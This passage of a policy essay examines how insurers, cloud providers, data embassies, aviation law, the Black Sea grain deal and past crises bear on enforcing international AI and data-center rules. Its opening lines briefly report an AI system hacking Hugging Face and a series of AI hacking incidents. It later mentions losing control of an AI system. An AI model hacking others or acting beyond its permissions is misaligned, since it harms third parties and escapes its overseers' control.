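Liability could give insurers a reason to enforce the promises. If courts made developers pay for harm caused by their models, an insurer covering that harm would want to see the auditor's report and could charge more after a bad one. OpenAI already faces a class action over its AI's hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McGuireWoods says that companies with strong AI risk controls will be better placed to negotiate their insurance. But it also describes new exclusions that let insurers avoid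 paying for some harm involving generative AI, and an insurer that has excluded a harm has little reason to check the controls against it.

Even if the commitment carried a penalty, it would not be a shared rule between rivals. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, three of the five largest owners of compute. Beijing would also have little reason to trust an auditor chosen by OpenAI. Duball links the accord to a series of AI hacking incidents and to developers' calls for a slower pace, so the accord is weak evidence that insurance costs can make governments act.

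### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit

Cloud companies can punish customers without a government's help. Their contracts set out what customers may do, and the provider can often change the main agreement on its own, according to *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*, a guide by the international law firm A&O Shearman. A provider could require customers to declare military work, keep that work in separate buildings, and accept suspension if they broke the terms.

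Microsoft used this power against part of a state's armed forces in 2025. On August 6 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company began a review with an outside law firm and examined its own business records rather than the unit's data. On September 25 it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

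The case shows that a company can write a rule, judge a breach and impose a penalty within seven weeks. But journalists, not Microsoft, discovered the breach. Microsoft's privacy promises to customers limited what it could look at. The penalty was also narrow, because other Israeli military contracts continued. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

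A customer that can easily switch cloud providers loses little when one cuts it off. The European Union's Data Act requires cloud companies to make switching easier. This protects hospitals and banks if a provider fails or a site is bombed, but it also helps a customer that has broken the rules move to another provider. Providers could prevent this by all refusing the same customer, but competition law might treat that as an illegal boycott unless a government authorized it.

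Shared technical standards raise a similar problem. Providers could agree on a common way to record which machines serve armed forces, so that an auditor could confirm at any company's site that those machines are kept separate from the others. But an enemy that obtained the records could use them to choose targets.

### Data embassies

An embassy is foreign premises that the host's police may not enter without permission. A data embassy applies a similar idea to computing. One country's data or computing sits in another country but remains under the first country's law. World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes several versions:

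| Host | Guest | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Estonia (2017), Monaco (2021) | Agreements between the two governments; Estonia's premises have diplomatic-style protection |
| Bahrain | Foreign customers, including some under Swiss law | A Bahraini law that lets foreign law apply in designated clouds, with case-by-case approval |
| Saudi Arabia (draft) | Foreign governments and companies | A proposed law backed by agreements with guest governments or regulatory approval |

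Estonia wanted a backup abroad after large cyberattacks in 2007. If an attack disabled its computers at home, it could restore government records from Luxembourg.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law goes further by covering data processing as well as storage. It would create private hubs used only under a guest country's law, extended hubs where an operator or its users may work under that law, and virtual hubs where foreign customers share a data center but keep their own country's legal protection. Tayara says in *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model* that the kingdom was the first G20 country to publish a comprehensive framework of this kind, and expects it to attract investors who want legal clarity.

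The World Economic Forum has also published a framework for negotiating such agreements. It recommends clear rules on jurisdiction and disputes, encryption whose keys no intermediary holds, independent audits, and a workable way to leave. *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI* (Li and Mueller, 2026) advises governments to settle beforehand what happens if the host invokes emergency powers.

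If the host does so and its police enter the building, the guest can invoke the dispute procedure, but no court can send officers to remove the police. Encryption should keep stored records unreadable as long as the keys are elsewhere, and the guest can switch to another copy. Other governments may then refuse to place data there, which would hurt a country trying to become a computing hub.

These protections are weaker for AI than for stored records. A computer normally has to decrypt data to process it, and the protected areas in existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state. A guest can copy a population register to another country overnight, but it can't quickly replace thousands of AI chips that the host has seized. The more computing a guest does abroad, the more it depends on the host wanting to keep a good reputation.

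The agreement also binds only the host and the guest. Bahrain's law promised foreign customers their own legal protections, but it placed no obligation on Iran, and the damage was so extensive that Amazon couldn't restore its cloud region there. A foreign government with data in a bombed building would at least have its own reason to protest. If many governments used the same site, an attacker would have to consider how all of them might respond.

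Data embassies could make other rules harder to enforce. If the host's officials may not enter, they can't check for a forbidden training run, so an agreement limiting training would need the guest's consent to inspections. The World Economic Forum suggests that states set up data embassies with trusted political allies first. That is sensible for protecting data, but the United States and China are then unlikely to host each other.

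### Blocs or common interests

The main objection to market enforcement is that companies obey their home governments. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it hadn't suspended services to the court itself, but the episode worried European governments that rely on American software. Microsoft has promised to go to court if anyone orders it to suspend its European cloud operations, according to A&O Shearman, but that promise doesn't commit it to disobeying the order if it loses.

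Governments may respond to such risks by moving computing closer to home. More than 100 countries require some data to stay within their territory, and in June 2026 the European Union proposed a framework for deciding which cloud services count as sovereign. A&O Shearman reports that companies are building smaller national data centers in Europe rather than larger ones serving the continent. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. These choices make each bloc's computing more secure but leave the blocs with fewer shared investments.

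Supporters of the argument from market necessity can reply that losses may be linked even when the buildings are separate. The World Economic Forum warns that the growing use of debt to build AI infrastructure could spread a failure through the wider financial system. Benyon notes that an insurer can be exposed to the same data center through its property, cyber, credit and political risk businesses at once. A government has some reason not to attack if its own banks and pension funds would lose money, even if it doesn't care about the victim.

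Losses on shared investments could make an agreement easier to keep. In the earlier repeated game, a state kept an agreement if its δ, the weight it puts on the next round, was at least 0.5. Suppose a state also loses 1 from shared investments in every round in which it attacks. Cheating alone then yields 4 instead of 5 and mutual cheating 0 instead of 1, while mutual compliance still yields 3. The lowest δ at which the state keeps the agreement falls to (4 − 3)/(4 − 0), or 0.25. If retaliation takes four rounds, this minimum falls from 0.84 to 0.71.

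The attacks of 2026 don't contradict this reply, because Iran, Russia and their opponents had little commercial stake in the sites they hit. The United States and China have far more business with each other. But these ties discourage attacks much more than they discourage secret training, because the investors who would lose money from a bombing may profit when a company gains a lead. And each time a government replaces a data center's foreign owners and lenders with domestic ones, fewer people in a rival country would lose money if the site were destroyed.

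## How have mixed public and private regimes worked between rivals in other fields?

In civil aviation and under the Black Sea grain agreement, governments wrote the rules, and private companies could stop the traffic if the risk grew too high. Airlines and shipowners send valuable property within rivals' reach every day, much of it leased from or insured by companies in other countries. Civil aviation has had shared rules since 1944, and they have survived the Cold War and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Black Sea grain agreement lasted less than a year, but Russia and Ukraine kept it going while they were at war.

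### Who can ground an airline

The Chicago Convention of 1944 recognizes that each country has complete and exclusive sovereignty over its airspace. An airline therefore needs permission from every country it flies to. The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. The Soviet Union joined in 1970.

Governments agree through ICAO on technical standards for areas such as pilot training and aircraft maintenance. A government can notify ICAO that its rules differ. However, other countries have to accept its pilots' licenses and aircraft certificates only if its rules meet the minimum standards, and they might bar its airlines if its rules fall short.

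ICAO also audits how well each government supervises its airlines, and publishes a warning if it finds a "significant safety concern", but it can't ground airlines. Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021) explains that the agency cannot close a country's airspace or condemn an airline for poor safety. But national regulators can act on the audit's findings. After an audit of Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the US regulator lowered Thailand's safety rating, which kept its airlines from opening American routes. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

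Private companies can also ground aircraft. Leasing companies own roughly half of the world's airliners and can repossess one if the airline stops paying or lets its insurance lapse. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they would cancel most cover for damage to third parties from war and terrorism. Many airlines couldn't fly without this cover, so governments provided it.

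Under the convention, if governments can't settle a dispute by negotiation, ICAO's Council, which the member states elect, decides the case. The governments in the dispute can't vote, and no member has a veto. The losing side can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, and the appeal suspends most decisions until the court rules. Every member must close its airspace to an airline that ignores a final decision, but a government that ignores one only loses its votes in ICAO.

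### Flight 007 and a new article

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had strayed far off course between Alaska and Seoul and crossed Soviet territory. The Soviet government at first denied shooting it down, then called it a spy plane.

When a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, other governments knew who was responsible within hours, because listening posts in Japan had recorded the pilot's radio messages. Finding out why the airliner was in Soviet airspace took ten years. The Soviet navy secretly recovered the flight recorders, and Russia gave the tapes to the International Civil Aviation Organization only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The tapes indicated that the crew had made a navigation error.

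The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution on the attack, but other countries could turn away Soviet aircraft without the Council's permission. Many Western governments suspended flights by Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, and pilots' unions in several countries boycotted flights to Moscow. Most of these penalties ended within weeks.

In May 1984 ICAO's members unanimously adopted an amendment, Article 3 bis, requiring states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It took effect only in October 1998, when enough members had ratified it. Many lawyers thought customary law already forbade such attacks, so the amendment may have changed governments' obligations very little.

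The article deals with misuse differently from the law of war. It requires governments to prohibit the deliberate use of civil aircraft for improper purposes, but the *Chicago Convention* adds that this provision does not affect the ban on using weapons against them. An airliner therefore keeps its protection even if someone misuses it, although states retain their right of self-defense. Under the law of war, a data center can lose its protection as soon as an army uses it to choose targets. Governments can accept the stricter rule for airliners because they have the safer option of ordering a suspicious aircraft to land and then searching it.

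The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union also agreed in 1985 to connect their air traffic controllers around the North Pacific so they could warn each other about stray aircraft. None of them wanted another mistake over a stray aircraft, so the arrangement needed no penalties. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 relies on the same motive.

### An eleven-year wait for a ruling on MH17

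On July 17, 2014, a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Ukraine had closed the airspace below 32,000 feet because of fighting between the government and Russian-backed separatists, but the airliner was flying at 33,000. According to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the country concerned decides whether to restrict flights over a conflict zone, so the agency could not have closed the route itself.

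International investigators traced the missile launcher to a Russian army brigade, which Russia denies. In 2015 Russia vetoed a proposal for a UN criminal tribunal. Australia and the Netherlands took the case to ICAO's Council in March 2022, according to the American Society of International Law. On May 12, 2025, the Council found that Russia had broken Article 3 bis. ICAO says this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members.

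Russia appealed to the ICJ that September. ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), an article from a Russian state news agency, quotes the foreign ministry as calling the Council biased and under Western control. The ministry also points out that the appeal has frozen the decision. If Russia loses the appeal and still refuses to comply, it will lose its votes in ICAO's Assembly. It already has no vote on the Council because it failed to win a seat in 2022 and 2025. Thome's *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (2026) also does not list Russia among the members of the enlarged 40-member Council.

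The appeal depends partly on Article 89 of the convention, which preserves governments' "freedom of action" in war. Russia argues that the convention therefore doesn't cover what states do in an armed conflict, and that the Council had no authority to judge the case. The Council answered that force complying with the UN Charter and the law of war doesn't violate Article 3 bis. Pezzano (2026) goes further in *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, arguing that a state can't use a war it started illegally to escape its obligations. He accepts that this would be hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body has found that Russia was committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

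If the ICJ accepts Russia's reading, the ban on shooting at airliners will mostly apply in peacetime. A treaty protecting data centers would have the same weakness if it included a clause like Article 89, since all the attacks on them in 2026 took place during wars.

### How Russia kept the leased aircraft

Russian airlines had 515 leased aircraft when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026). The European Union banned leasing aircraft to Russia, and foreign lessors demanded their planes back. Russia then banned aircraft exports and let its airlines register foreign-owned planes at home. Many were still registered in Bermuda or Ireland, although the Chicago Convention forbids registering an aircraft in two countries at once.

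Foreign regulators responded within weeks. Bermuda suspended the safety certificates of the aircraft on its register, and the European Union banned airlines certified in Russia. Lessors seized some aircraft at foreign airports. Even China, which imposed no sanctions, reportedly turned away Russian aircraft that were still registered abroad. ICAO also issued a safety warning.

None of this brought back the aircraft already in Russia. 4 Pump Court (2025), a set of London barristers' chambers, notes that most of the 147 aircraft in the main insurance case were still there and carrying passengers.

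The court in that case had to decide who had caused the loss. The lessors' ordinary "all risks" insurers would have to pay if the airlines had kept the planes for commercial reasons, and the war risks insurers would have to pay if the Russian government was responsible. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the High Court found that the lessors lost the aircraft on March 10, 2022, when Russia banned their export, so the war risks insurers were liable. The aircraft and engines were insured for over $4.5 billion.

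The court found that a government's act had caused the loss, and it didn't need that government's consent to do so. But the ruling bound only the lessors and their insurers, who are still disputing it. AerCap, the largest lessor, won just over $1 billion, about half of what it had sought under its all-risks cover, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling* (2026). In their appeal, the insurers dispute whether there was a "total loss", according to 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal in AerCap Ireland Ltd v AIG*. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* describes a separate trial in which lessors are claiming under the insurance that the Russian airlines had arranged.

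Russia eventually paid for some of the planes. By 2025 its airlines had settled claims on 204 of the 407 aircraft that remained after others had been seized, returned or bought, Meduza reports. Much of the money came from the state. The airlines probably settled partly because clear title lets them fly a plane abroad without the risk that a lessor will seize it. That risk was evidently not enough to make them settle claims on the other 203. In November 2026 the transport ministry proposed letting airlines keep using leased planes until the end of 2028.

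### Inspecting grain ships in wartime

Russia's invasion stopped commercial shipping from Ukraine's Black Sea ports. On July 22, 2022, Russia and Ukraine signed separate copies of an agreement in Istanbul, so that neither had to sign a document with the other. Turkey signed both, with the United Nations as a witness. Both countries promised not to attack participating merchant ships or the port facilities that served them. In a parallel memorandum, the UN committed to helping Russia export its own food and fertilizer.

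Russia mainly wanted to be sure that the ships weren't bringing in weapons. A coordination center in Istanbul, with staff from Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the UN, handled each voyage:

1. The shipowner applied, and all parties had to approve the ship.
2. A joint team searched it in Turkish waters on its way to Ukraine. *Joint Coordination Centre for the Black Sea Grain Initiative* explains that the inspectors were looking for unauthorized cargo or crew.
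3. The ship followed a fixed corridor to one of three ports while the center tracked it. Each side told its own armed forces to let the ship pass, according to PortNews' *More than 720,000 metric tons of grain and foodstuff exported from Ukraine* (2022).
4. Another joint team searched the ship on its way out.

Insurers would not have covered the voyages without these arrangements. Once the agreement was in place, the London insurer Ascot and the broker Marsh offered up to $50 million of cargo and war cover per voyage.

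Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa within a day, putting the promise not to attack in doubt. Russia said the strike had destroyed a warship and a store of American missiles. Even so, the first ship left on August 1, and 1,003 voyages carried 32.8 million metric tons of food over the following year, according to a United Nations update (2023).

### How the inspections ran down

Russia suspended its participation in the Black Sea grain deal on October 29, 2022, after a drone attack on its fleet at Sevastopol. UN and Turkish inspectors continued inspections without the Russians, and ships kept sailing, although the insurer Ascot stopped offering cover for new voyages. Russia returned four days later, after Turkey mediated and Ukraine promised in writing not to use the corridor for military operations.

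The following spring, the agreement weakened more slowly. The table combines inspection figures from Ship Technology and the United Nations with UN export figures.

| Month | Inspections per day | Exports (million metric tons) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| March 2023 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| April 2023 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| May 2023 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| June 2023 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| July 1–14, 2023 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

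Russia could slow the traffic without breaking any promise not to attack, because every ship needed its approval. It restricted ships bound for the port of Pivdennyi, demanding that Ukraine reopen a pipeline that had carried Russian ammonia there before the war. From June 1 to 4 the center inspected no ships because the sides couldn't agree, according to Interfax's *Almost 32 mln tonnes of food exported from Ukraine*. The center approved no new ships after June 27. By July 15 only one vessel was left, and it was loading in Odesa.

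Russia withdrew on July 17, complaining that the promised help for its own exports had not come. It could easily choose when to leave because the agreement ran for only 120 days at first, and in 2023 Russia would extend it by only 60 days at a time. Cooperation in the repeated game described earlier depends on having no known last round, but here each renewal date could be the last. Commercial ties with other countries didn't prevent the withdrawal either, even though China was the largest single buyer of the grain.

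### A corridor without Russia's consent

After withdrawing, Russia bombed Ukraine's ports and warned that it would treat ships heading there as possible carriers of military cargo. In August 2023, Ukraine opened its own corridor, where nobody searched ships on Russia's behalf. The ships kept close to the Black Sea's western coast and passed through the waters of Romania and Bulgaria, both NATO members.

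Ukrainian force now protected merchant ships in place of Russia's promise. Missiles and sea drones had driven most of the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea, so Russia could no longer easily stop the ships. That November, Ukraine, Marsh and Lloyd's insurers launched a program called Unity, which offered up to $50 million of cover for a ship and another $50 million for its liabilities. Ukrainian state money backed part of the risk, which lowered premiums.

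In its first year the corridor carried around 60 million tons of cargo, roughly two thirds of it farm products, according to Ukrainian officials. That is more food than was shipped under the negotiated agreement in a similar period, though harvests and the number of open berths also affected the totals. Some ships were still hit. In November 2023 a missile struck one as it entered port and killed the pilot guiding it. By then the corridor no longer depended on a shared rule, because Ukraine was defending the ships and Russia was attacking when it could.

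### Which job failed first

| Job | Civil aviation | Black Sea grain agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Governments, through ICAO | Russia, Ukraine and Turkey, with the UN's help |
| Monitoring | ICAO auditors and national regulators | Joint inspection teams |
| Judging | Each regulator for its own airspace; ICAO's Council and the ICJ for disputes | The parties themselves, by agreement |
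| Punishing | Regulators, lessors and insurers | Nobody, except by withdrawing |

Monitoring was the first part of the Black Sea arrangement to fail, because it needed the consent of Russia, the government most likely to leave. When Russia suspended its participation in October, the other parties showed that they could inspect ships without it, but only as long as Russia did not attack. After Russia's final withdrawal, insurers and shipowners came back once Ukraine could protect the route.

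In aviation, monitoring held up much better. Judging the MH17 case was slow, and punishment over the leased aircraft could not be enforced inside Russia. The system kept working elsewhere because no single government could shut it down. A regulator in Tokyo or Brussels can ban an airline without asking Moscow, and Russia still follows many of the shared standards because its airlines want to fly to countries such as Turkey and China. Even the general rules on airspace could be suspended between some countries and kept between others. In 2022 Russia and the European Union closed their skies to each other's airlines, while Chinese and Gulf airlines kept flying over Russia.

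### Aircraft, ships and data centers

The leased aircraft are a close precedent for a host government seizing foreign-owned chips. If a Gulf state seized an American company's data center during a dispute, the owner could claim on its insurance, and Washington could hold up replacement chips, much as Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts to Russia. But the chips, like the aircraft, would keep running for years, and nobody outside the country could take them back.

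The host would also give up less than Russia did, because a data center never has to leave the country, while an airliner that can't leave Russia loses its most profitable routes. The data center's services do cross borders, so other governments could copy the aviation regulators and bar a company from selling AI services in their markets unless inspectors had approved its data centers. That would put pressure on a company with customers abroad, but it would do little to stop a government from training a model for its own army.

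Ships were easier to check than data centers are. An average search took two to four hours, inspectors could tell weapons from grain by sight, and the cargo was hard to swap unnoticed between Istanbul and Odesa. A server's use can change in seconds, so a single visit proves little. The Russian inspectors also never had to enter Ukraine, and they learned nothing valuable from looking at grain.

Some parts of AI verification could use this arrangement. Inspectors from both sides could count chips at a neutral port before delivery, and the sealed facility for rerunning samples of a data center's work could be in a neutral country. But the equipment that records the work would still have to be inside the data center, and the data center's owner could obstruct it as easily as Russia obstructed the ship inspections.

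The later corridor would be even harder to copy. The grain traveled in hundreds of ships, so the trade could withstand the loss of one, and $50 million was a useful amount of insurance for a single voyage. The Colossus 2 data center cost about 700 times that amount and can't be moved out of range.

Aviation's decentralized penalties also work best against a country that depends on others. Russia relied on Western aircraft, lessors and insurers. The United States was in a stronger position in July 1988, when one of its warships mistook Iran Air flight 655 for a military aircraft and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. ICAO's Council deplored the use of weapons but imposed no penalty, and American airlines kept flying. Iran sued at the ICJ, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. The United States has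 most of the world's AI compute on its territory, so it would have at least as much protection from other countries' penalties if it broke a rule on AI.

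## Do crises produce rules that rivals then keep?

Governments added an explicit ban on shooting at airliners to the Chicago Convention only after flight 007 was shot down. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House, a London policy institute, think binding rules on AI may need a similar shock. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), they argue that better summits won't produce such rules, because the United States sees no reason to restrain its own industry by treaty and China can't accept outsiders examining its companies' models. But if an AI failure froze financial markets, or people lost control of an AI system, governments might decide that doing nothing was worse than cooperating.

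Such a shock is a focusing event, a rare, visible event that draws attention to a problem and makes new policy politically possible. Leaders have to decide quickly, and opponents find it harder to block them. The opportunity is short because attention moves on and opponents recover. Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis, and they call planning for one "explicitly second-best" to an agreement reached beforehand.

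### Four conditions from three crises

Their evidence comes from desk research, interviews with crisis experts in 2025 and three case studies: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. They chose these because the crises differed in scale and governments responded to them in different ways. They credit the success of the financial response to four conditions:

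- **Harm shared evenly.** All the major powers suffer, so none can treat the crisis as a rival's problem.
- **Existing institutions.** Governments already have a forum, a legal power or a monitoring system that they can use.
- **Agreed facts.** Governments accept the same account of what happened and why.
- **Concentrated authority.** A few officials or experts can act quickly, and others accept their right to do so.

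In 2008 more than $2 trillion in assets disappeared, and banks failed in many countries at once. Specialists understood how losses spread between banks, and central banks had emergency powers. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers. New bank standards, known as Basel III, followed. Regulators now score the largest banks by their importance to the financial system, and any that score above a threshold automatically face closer supervision and must hold more capital.

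Of the three cases, Basel III comes closest to a rule that rivals keep, since both China and the United States apply much of it. But the committee that writes the standards can't enforce them, and each country decides when to put them into law. China's rules for the last part took effect in January 2024. American regulators proposed theirs in 2023, met strong opposition from banks and still hadn't adopted them at the end of 2025. The standards are also meant to make each country's own banks safer, which most governments want anyway, whereas a limit on AI training would require them to give up a possible advantage over a rival.

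WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped its spread by registering a web domain that the program checked. Britain then strengthened its national response to cyberattacks, but Chatham House finds that the attack produced very little international governance.

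In June 2017, weeks after WannaCry, a UN group of government experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese failed to agree on how international law applies to cyber operations. A few days later the NotPetya attack used the same software flaw as WannaCry and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Western governments blamed the Russian military. The harm WannaCry had done to hospitals evidently did not deter the next attack.

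COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The scale and urgency of the pandemic did not make governments cooperate. They disputed where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and blamed each other. Wilkinson and colleagues think the World Health Organization (WHO) was too weak to coordinate them. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but the agreement's commitments on sharing vaccines are weak, and the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

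The pandemic also tested a rule from an earlier crisis. China had concealed early cases of SARS in 2002 and 2003. In response, WHO members agreed in 2005 to report any potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. On December 31, 2019, WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from a notice on a local government website, without a formal report from Beijing. WHO could ask China for information but had no way to punish a delay.

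### A telegraph line after Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and slow communication made the crisis more dangerous. American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

On June 20, 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum to set up a hotline for emergencies. It was a pair of teleprinters connected by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government had to keep its own end working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The memorandum did not oblige either leader to send a warning, tell the truth or reply. It contained no penalties and named nobody to judge a complaint.

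The hotline worked because both leaders wanted to avoid an accidental war. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson sent aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't mistake the flight for an attack on Egypt. But neither side has to use the line. In November 2024, during the war in Ukraine, the Kremlin's spokesman said that the secure link between the two presidents was not in use.

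The crisis probably sped up the agreement, but the United States had already proposed faster communication between governments at disarmament talks in April 1962, six months before the crisis.

### Two conventions after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected the fallout. The Soviet government announced the accident only that evening. Five months after the explosion, IAEA members adopted two conventions.

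The Convention on Early Notification applies when a release of radioactive material may affect safety in another country. The government responsible must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where, and then supply information that helps them protect people. The convention does not require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

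The second convention lets a country that suffers an accident ask other members or the IAEA for help. They must quickly say whether they can provide it, but they don't have to agree to help.

Enforcement is weak under both. If talks don't settle a dispute, a member can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but countries can opt out of both procedures when they join, as the Soviet Union, the United States and China all did.

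In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts reaching other countries were harmless, so Russia may have had no duty to report under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The convention also gave nobody the power to inspect the plant.

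Chernobyl supports part of the Chatham House argument. The IAEA gave governments somewhere to negotiate, and it had already published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency assistance in 1984 and 1985. Negotiators could turn these into treaties within weeks. But the harm was very uneven. The Soviet Union suffered most, much of Europe received some fallout and the United States received almost none. States therefore don't need to suffer equally to agree on a rule that requires little of them. The hotline and the conventions required governments to communicate, so they gave up some secrecy but no weapons or reactors. This was what Downs and colleagues call shallow cooperation, though it could still save lives.

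### Crises without rules and rules without crises

Estimating how often crises produce rules requires counting the crises that changed nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 serious crises led to 10 binding agreements and that governments made another 5 without a crisis. Two thirds of the agreements would then have followed a crisis, but only one crisis in ten would have led to an agreement. A historian who looked only at the agreements would greatly overestimate the chance that the next crisis will produce one.

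Wilkinson and colleagues avoid the crudest form of this mistake by including COVID-19, and they mention climate change as a danger that has so far produced inadequate commitments, but they omit many other cases. In December 2015, for example, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and no binding agreement on attacking power grids followed. The Baruch Plan failed even though the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were as shocking as any event of the century.

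Governments have also made binding rules without a disaster. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases on the continent and let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's stations. In one of the Chatham House paper's own examples, American officials drafted limits on HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, years before governments adopted the limits as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The draft was useful because politics eventually changed, though no single crisis forced the change.

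Three cases are also too few to show which conditions matter. A crisis can meet or fail each of the four conditions, which gives 16 possible combinations, and the case studies cover at most three. The list changes within the paper. Another version replaces concentrated authority with respected technical experts, and the conclusion gives five goals for preparation. The conditions are a sensible checklist, but nobody has tested whether they predict what follows a crisis.

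### When a shock makes the rivalry worse

Some crises end negotiations. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before a summit in Paris. Khrushchev demanded an apology, President Eisenhower refused, and the summit collapsed, along with hopes of an early ban on nuclear tests.

COVID-19 had a similar effect on relations with China. In March 2020 the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, failed to issue a joint statement because the United States wanted to call the disease the "Wuhan virus". In April Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of the virus. In May China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, officially because Australia was selling it too cheaply.

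A crisis can also produce cooperation and an arms race at once. While the United States and the Soviet Union were setting up the hotline, Soviet leaders were expanding a missile force that the Cuban crisis had shown to be weak. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and more than 1,000 by 1970. Some of that growth was already planned, so the crisis explains only part of it. If an AI crisis revealed that one country was far behind, its leaders might likewise decide they needed more computing power.

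Fear helps governments keep a rule, as the earlier repeated game shows. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a state facing retaliation after one round complied if its δ was at least 0.5. If a serious accident convinces its leaders that a world where both sides cheat is worth −1 to them instead of 1, the lowest δ at which they comply falls to (5 − 3)/(5 + 1), or 0.33. A government with a δ of 0.4 would then sign the agreement and keep it. If its successors forget the accident and value that world at 1 again, they will cheat. A rule made in a crisis therefore has to bring lasting benefits, or make cheating permanently worse for the cheater, before the fear wears off.

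Rivals also have to consent to the rule. Emergency powers let a finance minister overrule other officials at home, but no official has such powers over both the United States and China. In 2008 each country concentrated authority at home, and governments coordinated because they wanted much the same result.

### Does preparation decide the outcome?

Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises guarantee neither progress nor good rules, but argue that the outcome depends on what governments and companies do beforehand. They recommend drafting treaties in advance, in separate parts that negotiators can adapt to the crisis, and agreeing on which AI risks are unacceptable. They would give national AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments, formal powers for emergencies. They also propose joint investigations to help countries agree on what happened, and direct contacts between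 officials and between experts to speed up their response. Finally, they want developers to build in ways to shut down a dangerous model.

These steps could help with three of the four conditions. The fourth is that the crisis hurts the United States and China equally, which planning cannot bring about.

The IAEA's guidelines from before Chernobyl are good evidence that preparation helps, but COVID-19 shows its limits. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both then suffered heavy losses. The claim that preparation helps is also hard to disprove, because any failed response can look badly prepared afterwards.

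Preparation matters especially for verification. Governments would need years to build and test the equipment for checking a strict limit on AI training, so they would miss a short opportunity if they began only after a crisis. But under the Chatham House plan, countries would agree in general terms on how to manage compliance while drafting the treaty, and leave some of the hardest questions, about enforcement and sovereignty, until they approved it. By then the crisis would have given them a reason to agree quickly, but each would also know which side the rule favored.

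### After the data center strikes

The 2026 strikes on data centers were visible, but they met few of the conditions. Iran meant the harm to be uneven. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes a strategy of answering military force with economic pain, in which the targets included refineries and tourist attractions. China lost little in the Gulf strikes, so it had less reason to press Iran for a new rule.

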